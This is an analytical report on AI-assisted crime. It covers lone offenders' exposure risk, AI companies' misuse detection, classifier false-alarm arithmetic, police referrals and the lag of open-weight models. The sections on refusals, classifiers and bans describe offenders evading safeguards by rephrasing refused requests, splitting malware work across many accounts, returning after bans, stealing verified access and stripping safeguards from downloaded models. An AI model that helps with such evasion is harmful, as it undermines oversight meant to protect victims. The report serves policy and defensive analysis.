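The evidence also predates OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run. The forum data end in July 2026, and the TRM Labs index appeared in August. On balance, the evidence up to then suggests that offenders were changing what they bought rather than buying less overall. They seemed to need less help with code and more with phone numbers, accounts and getting money out of stolen data.

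## Is a criminal who works alone harder to catch?

A criminal who works alone is probably harder to catch, unless he makes mistakes. If he replaces his partners with AI, fewer people can inform on him, and arresting him stops only his own crimes. But he still deals with victims and companies, and he is responsible for work that he may not understand. Nobody has measured how these effects balance out for offenders who use AI. The best available guides are a simple calculation, studies of ordinary crime, and research on terrorists who acted alone.

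### What fewer contacts are worth

Suppose that each person or company an offender deals with has a 5 percent chance of exposing him to the authorities during a crime. This number is invented, as are the others in the example. If p is that chance and n is the number of contacts, the chance that at least one of them exposes him is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a criminal starts with five contacts: a developer, an access broker, a negotiator, a hosting firm and a launderer, and AI then replaces the first three.

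| | Five contacts | Two contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure per crime | 22.6% | 9.75% |
| Chance of exposure over ten crimes | 92.3% | 64.2% |
| Average number of crimes up to the one that exposes him | 4.4 | 10.3 |

Even a criminal with two contacts is more likely than not to be exposed within ten crimes. But on average he commits more than twice as many crimes before he is exposed.

The company that provides the AI is a new contact for the criminal. To bring his risk of exposure back to 22.6 percent, the company would have to expose him with a probability of 14.3 percent per crime, the same as the combined probability for the three partners the AI replaced. It might see more of the crime than any of them did. But to expose him, it would have to recognise the crime and tell the police, not just close his account.

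### Problems with the calculation

The formula treats the risk from each contact in each crime as independent. But an offender may have met all his partners on one forum, so that seizing a single server exposes every conversation. In the extreme case where either all his contacts expose him or none do, the risk is 5 percent whether he has five or two, so replacing three of them with AI doesn't reduce it. Partners may also be consistently reliable or unreliable. If one in 20 is an informer and the rest never talk, an offender who keeps the same five partners has a 22.6 percent chance of exposure after ten crimes, compared with 92.3 percent under the formula. In both cases the formula overstates how much safer AI makes him.

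Some contacts are also much more likely than others to expose a criminal. Suppose the launderer exposes him 15 percent of the time and the other four contacts 2 percent each. The total risk is 21.6 percent, close to the original figure, but replacing the developer, broker and negotiator with AI only lowers it to 16.7 percent. Volkov's case suggests that the greatest risk often comes from handling the money, since a cryptocurrency exchange held his passport details.

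Groups can reduce the risk from each partner by telling him less. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) uses the trade-off between efficiency and security to explain why some criminal organisations split into cells. If such precautions cut the risk per contact from 5 percent to 2 percent, five contacts would together be about as risky as two without precautions.

Nobody has a good estimate of p, the chance that a given member leaks the secret, for criminal gangs. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar formula to ask whether thousands of scientists could keep a hoax secret. From three exposed scandals, he estimated that each participant had at least a four-in-a-million chance per year of leaking the secret. At that rate, a gang of five would leak about once in 50,000 years. Grimes chose values that favoured the conspirators, and he ignored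 discovery by outsiders such as the police.

AI may also let each offender commit more crimes. An offender who commits 25 crimes with two contacts each runs the same 92.3 percent risk of being caught as one who commits ten crimes with five contacts each. The police might therefore catch the same share of offenders as before, but only after each had harmed two and a half times as many victims.

### Do groups get caught more often?

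Criminologists call the extra risk of getting caught when offending with others the "group hazard". *An empirical examination of the group hazard hypothesis* (2026) tests for it using a survey of nearly 73,000 school pupils in 31 countries, conducted between 2005 and 2007. Pupils who admitted an offence said whether they had acted alone the last time and whether anyone had found out. For seven of 11 offences, including shoplifting, vandalism and selling drugs, the police were three to seven percentage points more likely to find out about group crimes. For the other four, including robbery and burglary, acting in a group made no clear difference. Pupils who offended only with adults ran a higher risk for almost every offence.

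Using American police data, Lantz found in *Co-Offending and Arrest* (2020) that acting with others raised the risk of arrest for robbery and homicide but lowered it for assault.

These results only modestly support the idea that working alone is safer. Groups' higher risk of arrest probably comes partly from visibility, because police pay more attention to several teenagers on a street than to one. An online gang is no more visible than a single hacker, so its added risk is mostly that a partner talks or keeps records.

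### What the police lose when suppliers lose customers

Removing an access broker who supplies 50 attackers disrupts 50 offenders, while arresting a lone operator stops one. A police unit that can manage ten operations a year would disrupt 500 offenders by targeting such brokers, but stop only ten by targeting lone operators.

The gap is smaller in practice, because many customers find another supplier, as Huione's merchants did. If 45 of the broker's 50 customers replace him within weeks, the operation stops five people for good. That is still five times as many as arresting a lone operator would stop, but the advantage disappears if most attackers stop needing brokers.

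One advantage for the police is that nobody takes over a lone operator's work, so arresting him ends his crimes for as long as he is in prison. LSE's *Not all arrests reduce crime* (2015) describes a loose group of nine offenders who committed 37 offences over nearly five years in changing combinations. The average member of such a group is replaceable, so arresting one may not reduce crime. However, arresting a lone operator gives investigators no partners to pursue next, whereas the payments in Volkov's case also led them to a man in Indianapolis.

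Small offenders may also escape notice. Police already tend to prioritize ransomware groups that have many victims. Suppose one gang attacks 200 companies a year, while 40 lone operators attack five each. The total is the same, but none of the 40 would stand out on a list ranked by size. Their victims might also report to different police forces, which would each see only a few minor cases. Adding up the harm by method instead of by group would reveal the problem, but police would still have to investigate each operator separately.

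### The disadvantages of working alone

A criminal who works alone has to get every step right, or at least notice when the AI gets one wrong. A skilled partner might have noticed the open server that exposed the firewall campaign, or JadePuffer's missing key.

Mistakes like these can be added to the calculation as another contact. If the lone offender's errors and his AI provider each had a 7.4 percent chance of exposing him per crime, he would be as likely to be exposed as he was with five partners. His errors may become rarer as AI systems improve, but he will still be a poor judge of their work if he has never learned to do it himself.

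A criminal who works alone also cannot divide the legal risk with partners. In a gang, the negotiator can say that he never touched the victim's network, and the developer can say that he only wrote software. If police seize a lone operator's computer, they may find evidence of every step. The companies he uses keep records, and they have no reason to protect him. A loyal partner may refuse to talk, but a court order is enough to make a cryptocurrency exchange or hosting firm hand over its files.

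### How did the authorities find terrorists who acted alone?

Terrorism researchers have much more experience with this problem, because attackers who work alone are now common. According to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026*, most terrorist attacks and plots in the EU in 2025 involved lone actors or small cells. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, reports that the literature finds lone actors harder to catch than groups because they leave few traces.

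Counts of terrorist plots mostly support the view that people who act alone are harder to catch. CTC Sentinel (2025), a counterterrorism journal, lists 73 jihadist plots that European authorities foiled between January 2022 and March 2025, and 21 attacks that they did not prevent. People acting alone carried out all 21 attacks and planned 42 of the foiled ones. The authorities stopped two-thirds of the known plots by one person and all 31 of the others. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from the University of Maryland research centre START, examines 121 plots since 1993. About 63 percent of the plots by true or possible "lone wolves" had some success, although authorities or members of the public at least partly foiled 82 percent of all plots.

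Research in England and Wales suggests that lone attackers are easier to stop. *Study analyzes differences among lone, pair and group terror attackers* (2024) describes work by Jonathan Kenyon and colleagues on 143 people convicted of extremist offences. Of the lone attackers, 30 percent had completed their plan, compared with 41 percent of those in groups. The difference may come partly from the sample, because attackers who die are never convicted. Every count also omits plots that nobody noticed.

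Many lone actors gave themselves away. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, examined 55 cases in Europe and North America:

- 86 percent had told other people about their extremist convictions.
- 58 percent had given others the idea that they were involved in something suspicious and possibly violent.
- 26 percent had revealed a specific intention, such as killing a particular person.
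- Only 26 percent had taken any measures to keep the plot secret.

Almost half of the lone extremists studied by Schuurman and colleagues had some contact with the authorities while they were preparing, often over unrelated crimes. Most were not very isolated either, since 62 percent knew other extremists. The researchers warn that the few who do keep their plans to themselves, such as Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, may be the most dangerous.

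Buying materials also exposed plotters to detection. Simcox (2017), in *European Islamist Plots and Attacks Since 2014*, counted 142 plots up to May 2017. Only six of the 40 that involved explosives caused casualties, partly because acquiring the materials risks alerting the authorities. Plots involving knives caused casualties in 19 of 35 cases, and those involving vehicles did so in all six. A lone attacker is therefore hardest to stop when he can use something he already owns.

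Fast preparation also helps criminals. In an American analysis by START (2016), plots whose known preparations took no more than three weeks succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those that took about four months. The rate rose again to nearly 60 percent for longer plots, so speed is not the only factor. AI agents can reduce the preparation for a network attack from weeks to days or hours, which leaves less time for anyone to notice.

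### Where the comparison with terrorism fails

Terrorists usually want people to know what they believe. In an FBI study of 52 attacks by lone offenders, 96 percent of the offenders had produced writing or videos for others to see, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019). A fraudster has no reason to publicize his crimes, and his family may see only a man working at a computer. People who commit crimes for profit are therefore probably much less likely to reveal them to friends and relatives, though some do boast on forums.

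Another difference is that terrorism statistics measure whether the authorities stopped an attack beforehand, while police usually begin investigating ransomware or fraud after the victim has lost something. Most lone-actor terrorists carry out only one attack before police arrest or kill them (Craciunas and Muro, 2025). A profit-seeking offender wants to repeat the crime, and each new victim gives investigators more traces and another payment to follow. But he may live in a country that will not arrest him even if the police learn his name.

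Among 120 lone-actor terrorists in Europe, intelligence work led to the capture of 88 percent of the religiously motivated ones, while chance played a part in uncovering 40 percent of the right-wing ones, according to Professional Security's *Lone actor terror study*. The researchers thought the authorities were concentrating on religious extremists. If police concentrate on large ransomware brands, they may likewise find lone operators mostly by luck.

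### Informants, conspiracy charges and seized chats

Of the foiled American plots that START examined, 28.7 percent failed mainly because of informants, second only to the 36.2 percent that failed mainly because of surveillance. Informants also help to build a case. Authorities knew about 61 plots from when the plotters first communicated their intentions, but let 26 of them continue until there was a full plan or an attempted attack, probably to collect enough evidence to prosecute. In most of the 12 that reached the final stage, undercover officers supplied weapons that did not work.

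Undercover government agents can catch people who have no other partners. Of 33 people charged with planning attacks in the United States, nine had no co-conspirators except government agents, according to Inverse's *Lone Gunmen Outnumber Lone Wolf Terrorists, So We Shouldn't Fear ISIS's Twitter*. Critics ask whether some of them would have done anything without the agents' encouragement. But the agents could get involved only because the plotters were willing to deal with someone else.

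Conspiracy charges let American prosecutors act before a planned crime takes place, but they require an agreement between at least two people. An offender who plans an attack only with an AI system has made no such agreement. Prosecutors can still charge him with an attempt, or with the hacking, fraud or extortion itself, but they may have to wait longer and will have no accomplice to explain the evidence.

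When a criminal uses an AI system instead of a partner, his seized chats can replace some of the evidence the partner would have provided. They may record his plans in far more detail than he would have given a partner. But investigators first have to find him or learn which account he used. When two criminals message each other, each holds evidence against the other, so the police can start with whichever is easier to reach.

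AI also removes one reason for criminals to approach strangers. Someone who once had to ask for malware on a forum, where the seller might be an undercover officer, can now ask an AI system to write it. The police can still pose as a launderer if he needs one.

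## Can AI companies detect and stop crimes that police would miss?

AI companies can detect and stop some crimes that police would miss, because they may see an offender at work before any victim has something to report. So far they seem to be much better at cutting off offenders' access than at getting them caught. Banned users can open new accounts, and some have returned within days.

When an offender replaces his partners with one AI service, the company that runs it may see much of his work, and it serves many other offenders too. The company could therefore restore some of the exposure and leverage that police lose when offenders stop dealing with one another.

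### What an AI company can see

Offenders tell AI systems things they would hide from a stranger. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes an attacker who revealed its servers and keys while asking Google's Gemini for help, which let Google disrupt more of the operation. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the people behind one influence campaign had ChatGPT edit their internal work reports, which described their precautions against discovery.

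AI companies may also see a scheme early. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that a social media company usually notices an influence campaign once the posts are circulating, while Anthropic may see people planning it and writing the material.

But this exposes the offender only if someone at the company recognises the crime and tells the police, and the police act. If each of these happens half the time, the chance of exposure is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent per crime. That is less than the 14.3 percent needed to make up for the missing partners in the earlier example, where an offender replaced three of his five contacts with AI. If the police acted on only one referral in ten, the chance would fall to 2.5 percent.

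The ability to stop many offenders with one action is easier to recover, because an AI company can act without the police. Once it learns to recognise one offender's method, it can block everyone on its service who uses that method, without finding out who they are. The main weakness is that blocked offenders can move to another service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that offenders seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models for different parts of their work.

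### Refusals and classifiers

Companies' first safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that ChatGPT should refuse to help plan violence but still discuss it for historical or educational reasons. An offender who is refused can easily ask again in different words. Anthropic describes a user linked to a Chinese security agency who asked Claude for a report on people the authorities wanted to control. Claude refused, but the user rephrased the request and got similar help.

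A second safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks or flags suspicious ones without relying on the model's own judgement. OpenAI also uses lists of known illegal material and models that reason about what a user is doing. Google says it limits misuse of Gemini by using classifiers, building protections into the model and closing malicious accounts.

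In May 2026 one of Anthropic's biology screening classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The block led to an investigation that uncovered a platform giving dozens of researchers covert access to AI models. Another researcher, who was studying bird flu, could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic does not accuse these scientists of intending harm. But restricting criminals in the same way would be useful, because an offender limited to a weaker model has to do more of the work himself or find a partner.

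Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which have extra safeguards against it. This is encouraging, and the safeguards may have worked, but Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. Fewer offenders could try Mythos because it is not open to the general public.

### Watching an account over time

Some crimes can't be seen in any single conversation. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as having only human profiles, but about three-quarters of the profiles belonged to AI characters. Users had to buy coins to keep chatting. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 characters run by Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

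Each conversation looked like ordinary, legitimate role-play. The fraud depended on what the company had told its users and how it charged them, and neither appeared in the chats. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. One account running thousands of "single people" is much more suspicious than any of their conversations.

Offenders can also split a job into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware to spy on people inside Iran. Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when he divided the project into small web-development tasks and spread them over later sessions. In another case, a Russian buyer used Claude to evade European trade controls, and each request for a quote or a supplier's name looked mundane.

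The main reply to this objection is that companies can monitor the whole account. If a criminal makes 60 suspicious requests in a year and a classifier has a 5 percent chance of flagging each one, it has a 95 percent chance of flagging at least one. But ordinary users make many requests too. If an innocent person makes 1,000 requests in a year and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000, it has a 9.5 percent chance of flagging that person at least once.

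If the company investigates only accounts with two or more flags, it still catches 81 percent of such criminals, while the share of innocent people it investigates falls from 9.5 percent to 0.5 percent. An offender can make this less effective by spreading his requests across several accounts, as the Iranian did with 16, so the company also has to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

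Monitoring also has to be fast. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacker attacked European political organisations for a month and got inside at least 14 of the 42 he targeted. A member of the group ShinyHunters kept up his attacks with one stolen Claude login for about three weeks. Both offenders used access belonging to Anthropic's legitimate customers, which made them harder to spot. But one ShinyHunters break-in went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. If a company takes weeks to notice such a campaign, it may only be able to prevent later thefts.

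### Bans and shared warnings

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Of these accounts, 67.3 percent had used AI to write malware or similar tools. Nobody knows how many offenders Anthropic missed, so the share it catches is unknown.

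AI companies can ban people whom police cannot reach. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes closing accounts used by fraud networks that were probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a Cambodian network that had posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. OpenAI did not need the host government's permission for these bans, as foreign police would to raid a scam compound.

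However, a ban does little if the company cannot recognise the same person when they return. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind the covert research platform and its partners took down the networks that served it, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks he was using new subscriptions under new identities.

AI companies can also use milder penalties than permanent bans. ChatGPT can now end a conversation in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A company can justify a short pause with weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need, because a mistaken pause does less harm.

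Companies can also warn one another by sharing indicators, which are traces of an offender such as the web addresses and servers he uses. Sharing a server's address intrudes less on privacy than sharing conversations. The dating apps relied on several companies' AI models: Claude wrote the characters' messages, another company's model suggested replies for the paid humans who handled video calls, and a third model produced pictures. Anthropic told the other AI companies about their models' part in the apps, and told Apple and Google how the apps had avoided their app store checks.

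Google has an advantage in detecting crime because it can combine what it sees on Gemini with findings from Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins at other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both. Google found a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. It believes somebody developed the tool with AI and planned to use it widely, and that finding it may have prevented the attack.

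The last step is to tell the police. At OpenAI, automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context and pass the most serious cases on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. This test suits a threatened shooting much better than a fraud, in which the offender may spend weeks befriending a victim and never threaten anyone.

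### Identity checks and verified access

Identity checks could make bans last and give investigators a name. A banned user can return with a new email address if that is all the company asks for. If the company has checked his passport, he needs another identity to return, and a court can order the company to reveal the identity he used. A cryptocurrency exchange's passport check helped the FBI identify Volkov in this way.

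But criminals already get round identity checks elsewhere. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking offender who built up a stock of verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. If AI companies demanded passports, people would probably rent out their identities for AI accounts, as money mules do for bank accounts. Even so, the checks would bring back a handoff, because the offender would need someone willing to rent out an identity.

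Checking everyone would also burden millions of people who only want help with homework or email. Companies could instead leave ordinary uses open and check only the people who want the riskiest abilities.

It would also ease the objection that safeguards get in the way of legitimate security work. People who defend networks have to look for weaknesses and write tools that exploit them, so many of their requests look just like a criminal's. iTnews reports that some attackers took advantage of this by posing as students in hacking competitions. A classifier strict enough to block these attackers would also block real students.

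Anthropic similarly concluded that the only safe way to offer its strongest biology abilities is through programmes for trusted users. It had found two researchers using Claude to study venoms and toxins, work that could produce either painkillers or poisons. Its classifier mostly let them continue because it is designed to stop novices from making known weapons. The same reasoning applies to hacking, where a security firm proves who it is and what it does, and in return gets a model that blocks less of its work.

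When AI companies limit a model to verified users, criminals have a reason to steal those users' access. Anthropic says that criminals have tried to get restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. A Russian-speaking offender attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to access an unreleased version of Claude, but failed. Companies therefore have to keep monitoring security workers after verifying them.

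### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector mostly flags innocent people when criminals are rare. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000,000 accounts belong to criminals, and that its classifier detects 90 percent of those accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 90 criminal accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct.

The general formula uses b for the share of accounts that belong to criminals, known as the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate:

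P(criminal, given an alert) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Detecting more of the criminals would hardly help, because even if the classifier detected all 100, only 1 percent of its alerts would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that share to about 8 percent.

The company can also check each alert before acting on it. Suppose a human reviewer correctly identifies 95 percent of the flagged criminals and mistakes 2 percent of the flagged innocent people for criminals. Suppose also that a second signal, such as a payment card linked to a banned account, appears for 60 percent of the flagged criminals and 1 percent of the flagged innocent people. All these rates are invented to show how the checks combine.

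| Method | Criminals flagged, out of 100 | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Classifier, then human review | 86 | 200 | 30% |
| Classifier and second signal | 54 | 100 | 35% |
| Classifier, second signal, then human review | 51 | 2 | 96% |

Reviewing all 10,089 alerts at ten minutes each would take one person about 42 working weeks. Requiring the second signal would cut the alerts to 154, which would take about 26 hours to review, but it would miss almost half the criminals.

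The second signal must also be unrelated to the first. Suppose the second signal were a sign that the user was hiding his location. Security researchers often do this, and their questions also trigger hacking classifiers. If the signal appeared for 20 percent of the innocent people already flagged, 40 of them would remain after human review, and only 56 percent of the final flags would be correct.

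In early tests with partner companies, OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse images flagged 48 percent fewer images but found just as many abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). Each flag was therefore nearly twice as likely to be right. Detecting these images is easier than detecting fraud, though, because the image itself is the evidence.

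How much error a company can accept depends on how it responds to an alert. When only 1 percent of alerts are correct, an alert may justify a second automated check, but it cannot justify sending an officer to someone's home.

### What the law requires, and what happened after referrals

American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they learn of it, but does not require them to search for it. The centre reviews the reports and passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, though several may concern the same user.

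American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, but AI companies have no comparable duty to report users who seem to be preparing fraud or ransomware. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots, and most fraud would not qualify anyway.

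Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI referred users to the police more than 200 times in that quarter. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison and plans to start regular reports in early 2027.

The referrals with known outcomes concern threats of violence. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two that Anthropic made. In August 2026, a man told Claude he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told the San Francisco police four days later and banned his account. He said he had been joking, and by 4 September nobody had arrested or charged him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office. Automated monitoring flagged her messages, staff read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies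 arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. She told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

In the best-known case, OpenAI did not alert the police before a user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Its systems had flagged her account in June 2025, and its staff had reviewed it. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had banned her but had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. She had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

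About a dozen OpenAI employees had reviewed her activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. OpenAI has since said that it will report imminent and credible threats even when a user has not mentioned a target, method or time, and will set up a direct contact for Canadian police (MobileSyrup, 2026).

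The lower threshold should catch more people who are planning violence, and will also send police to more people who are not. One flagged account belonged to a killer, but to choose a sensible threshold, OpenAI would also need to know how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

Canada may set its own rules. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for violence, self-harm and suicide (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). Those protocols would still let companies decide how to handle fraud and ransomware. In September the prime minister promised that Parliament would deal with AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

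Police can also ask the company for data once they have a suspect. Government agencies made 794 requests for OpenAI users' data in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months. OpenAI handed over data in about two-thirds of those 309 requests.

### Is this surveillance?

Many people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and a system that looks for criminals has to screen everyone's conversations. In the example above, it flagged more than 100 innocent people for every criminal it found. People may also stop asking for help with addiction, abuse or violent thoughts if they know that staff could read their chats.

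The companies reply that software does most of the screening and that people read only what it flags. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and lets users appeal bans. It has also warned that frequent police referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, which is a reason to keep the threshold for referrals high.

These protections depend on the companies following rules that outsiders cannot check. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not published who decides to call the police, how quickly, or by what standard. Publishing the standard in general terms would help users, and criminals would learn from it only that they should not threaten people.

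Some AI companies offer zero data retention, an arrangement in which they agree not to keep the content of a customer's conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reason to want this, but it makes monitoring over time much harder. The covert research platform used such a service to hide what its customers were doing. Anthropic argues that basic record-keeping is necessary for its most sensitive biology abilities. Requiring the same record-keeping for hacking abilities would not affect most customers' privacy, but a law firm might have to choose between secrecy and advanced security tools.

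### Do companies have reason to look?

AI companies have to spend money to look for criminals, and they can lose customers by finding them. Publicity about misuse may also frighten buyers and regulators. Where the law requires a company to report only what it knows, the company can reduce what it has to report by looking less.

Companies still do more than the law requires. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish accounts of misuse, and a company that does nothing risks lawsuits and stricter rules if its product contributes to a disaster. But the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has found, rather than typical ones. None of the accounts includes the share of offenders a company catches.

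Outsiders could measure this with test accounts, much as McCoy and colleagues used test purchases to learn which banks served illegal pharmacies. An independent evaluator would pose as an offender. The company would agree to the test, but its monitoring staff would not know which accounts were fake. If the evaluator ran 50 such accounts and the company caught 30, the estimated detection rate would be 60 percent, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. The evaluator could also record how long each detection took, and whether the company only closed the account or would have told the police.

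## What if offenders use downloadable models or stolen accounts?

An AI company can monitor only the people who use its service and ban only the accounts it recognises as offenders'. An offender can avoid its safeguards by running an open-weight model himself, or avoid being recognised by using somebody else's account. In late 2026 the best downloadable models were roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones. That delay gives defenders time to fix software before offenders get equally strong tools, but it does little for scam victims or for equipment that nobody updates.

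Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards. Publishing weights also has benefits, such as letting a hospital run the model without sending patients' data to anyone and letting safety researchers examine it. But if one downloadable model is good enough for a particular crime, refusals by every closed service only inconvenience an offender who can run that model.

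### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Its score combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and its GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April. Two newer closed models had reached 171.

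Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers tune open-weight models more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the true gap wider.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability instead. He checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. AI companies may have had equally strong private models before that.

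In its own tests in July, AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and compared the release dates of models that did equally well. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security.

| Who measured, and what | Open-weight model | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
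|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, three newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months |
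| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |

The gap also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. Epoch AI's figure is for mid-October, but GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, when the gap was nearer five months. The gap on the day of release is the one that matters to defenders, because that is when offenders can get the model.

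### What does the lag buy?

Defenders who get a strong model first can use it to find and fix flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and that they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

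A head start protects a system only if the repair reaches it in time. If L is the lag, F the time defenders need to find and fix a flaw, and U the time users take to install the update, they are safe when

F + U < L

Suppose that finding and fixing a flaw takes 60 days and installing the update takes another 30. A lag of 180 days leaves 90 days to spare, but a lag of 93 days leaves only three. If users took 60 days to install the update, the 93-day lag would be too short.

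In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren argued that the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos model was moot because offenders would soon have similar abilities. They had them less than five months after Anthropic announced it. But Mozilla had used the first weeks to do more than a year's worth of repairs, so the restriction had some value even though it was bound to fail.

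### Where the lag does not help

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each in less than 48 hours and the fastest in 12. The time between publishing a fix and installing it therefore matters here, however far ahead the closed models are.

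The researchers spent about $100,000 on computing to attack Google's Chrome browser, but failed. Their attacks on the newest Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Both browsers now get weekly updates.

Some equipment rarely gets updates. SecureWorld's *Alert* points to old security cameras, door-access panels and building controls that owners may not know they have. For such a device U has no limit, so no lag is long enough. Much of the firewall campaign of early 2026 would also have worked at any lag, because the offender relied on weak passwords instead of new flaws.

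People who answer a scammer's messages cannot be updated like software. The AI that won volunteers' trust in Gressel and colleagues' experiment ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts downloadable models' average lag in general capability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. By that measure, they passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's general level long ago. Nobody has repeated the scam experiment with a downloadable model, but there is little reason to expect one to be much worse at friendly conversation. The head start has probably already run out for this kind of fraud.

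### What it takes to run a model privately

Downloading a model is free, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). If it is compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common, it needs 1.4 terabytes of fast memory. Storing it would take 18 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running it would take more memory. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, would fill two of these chips at the same compression.

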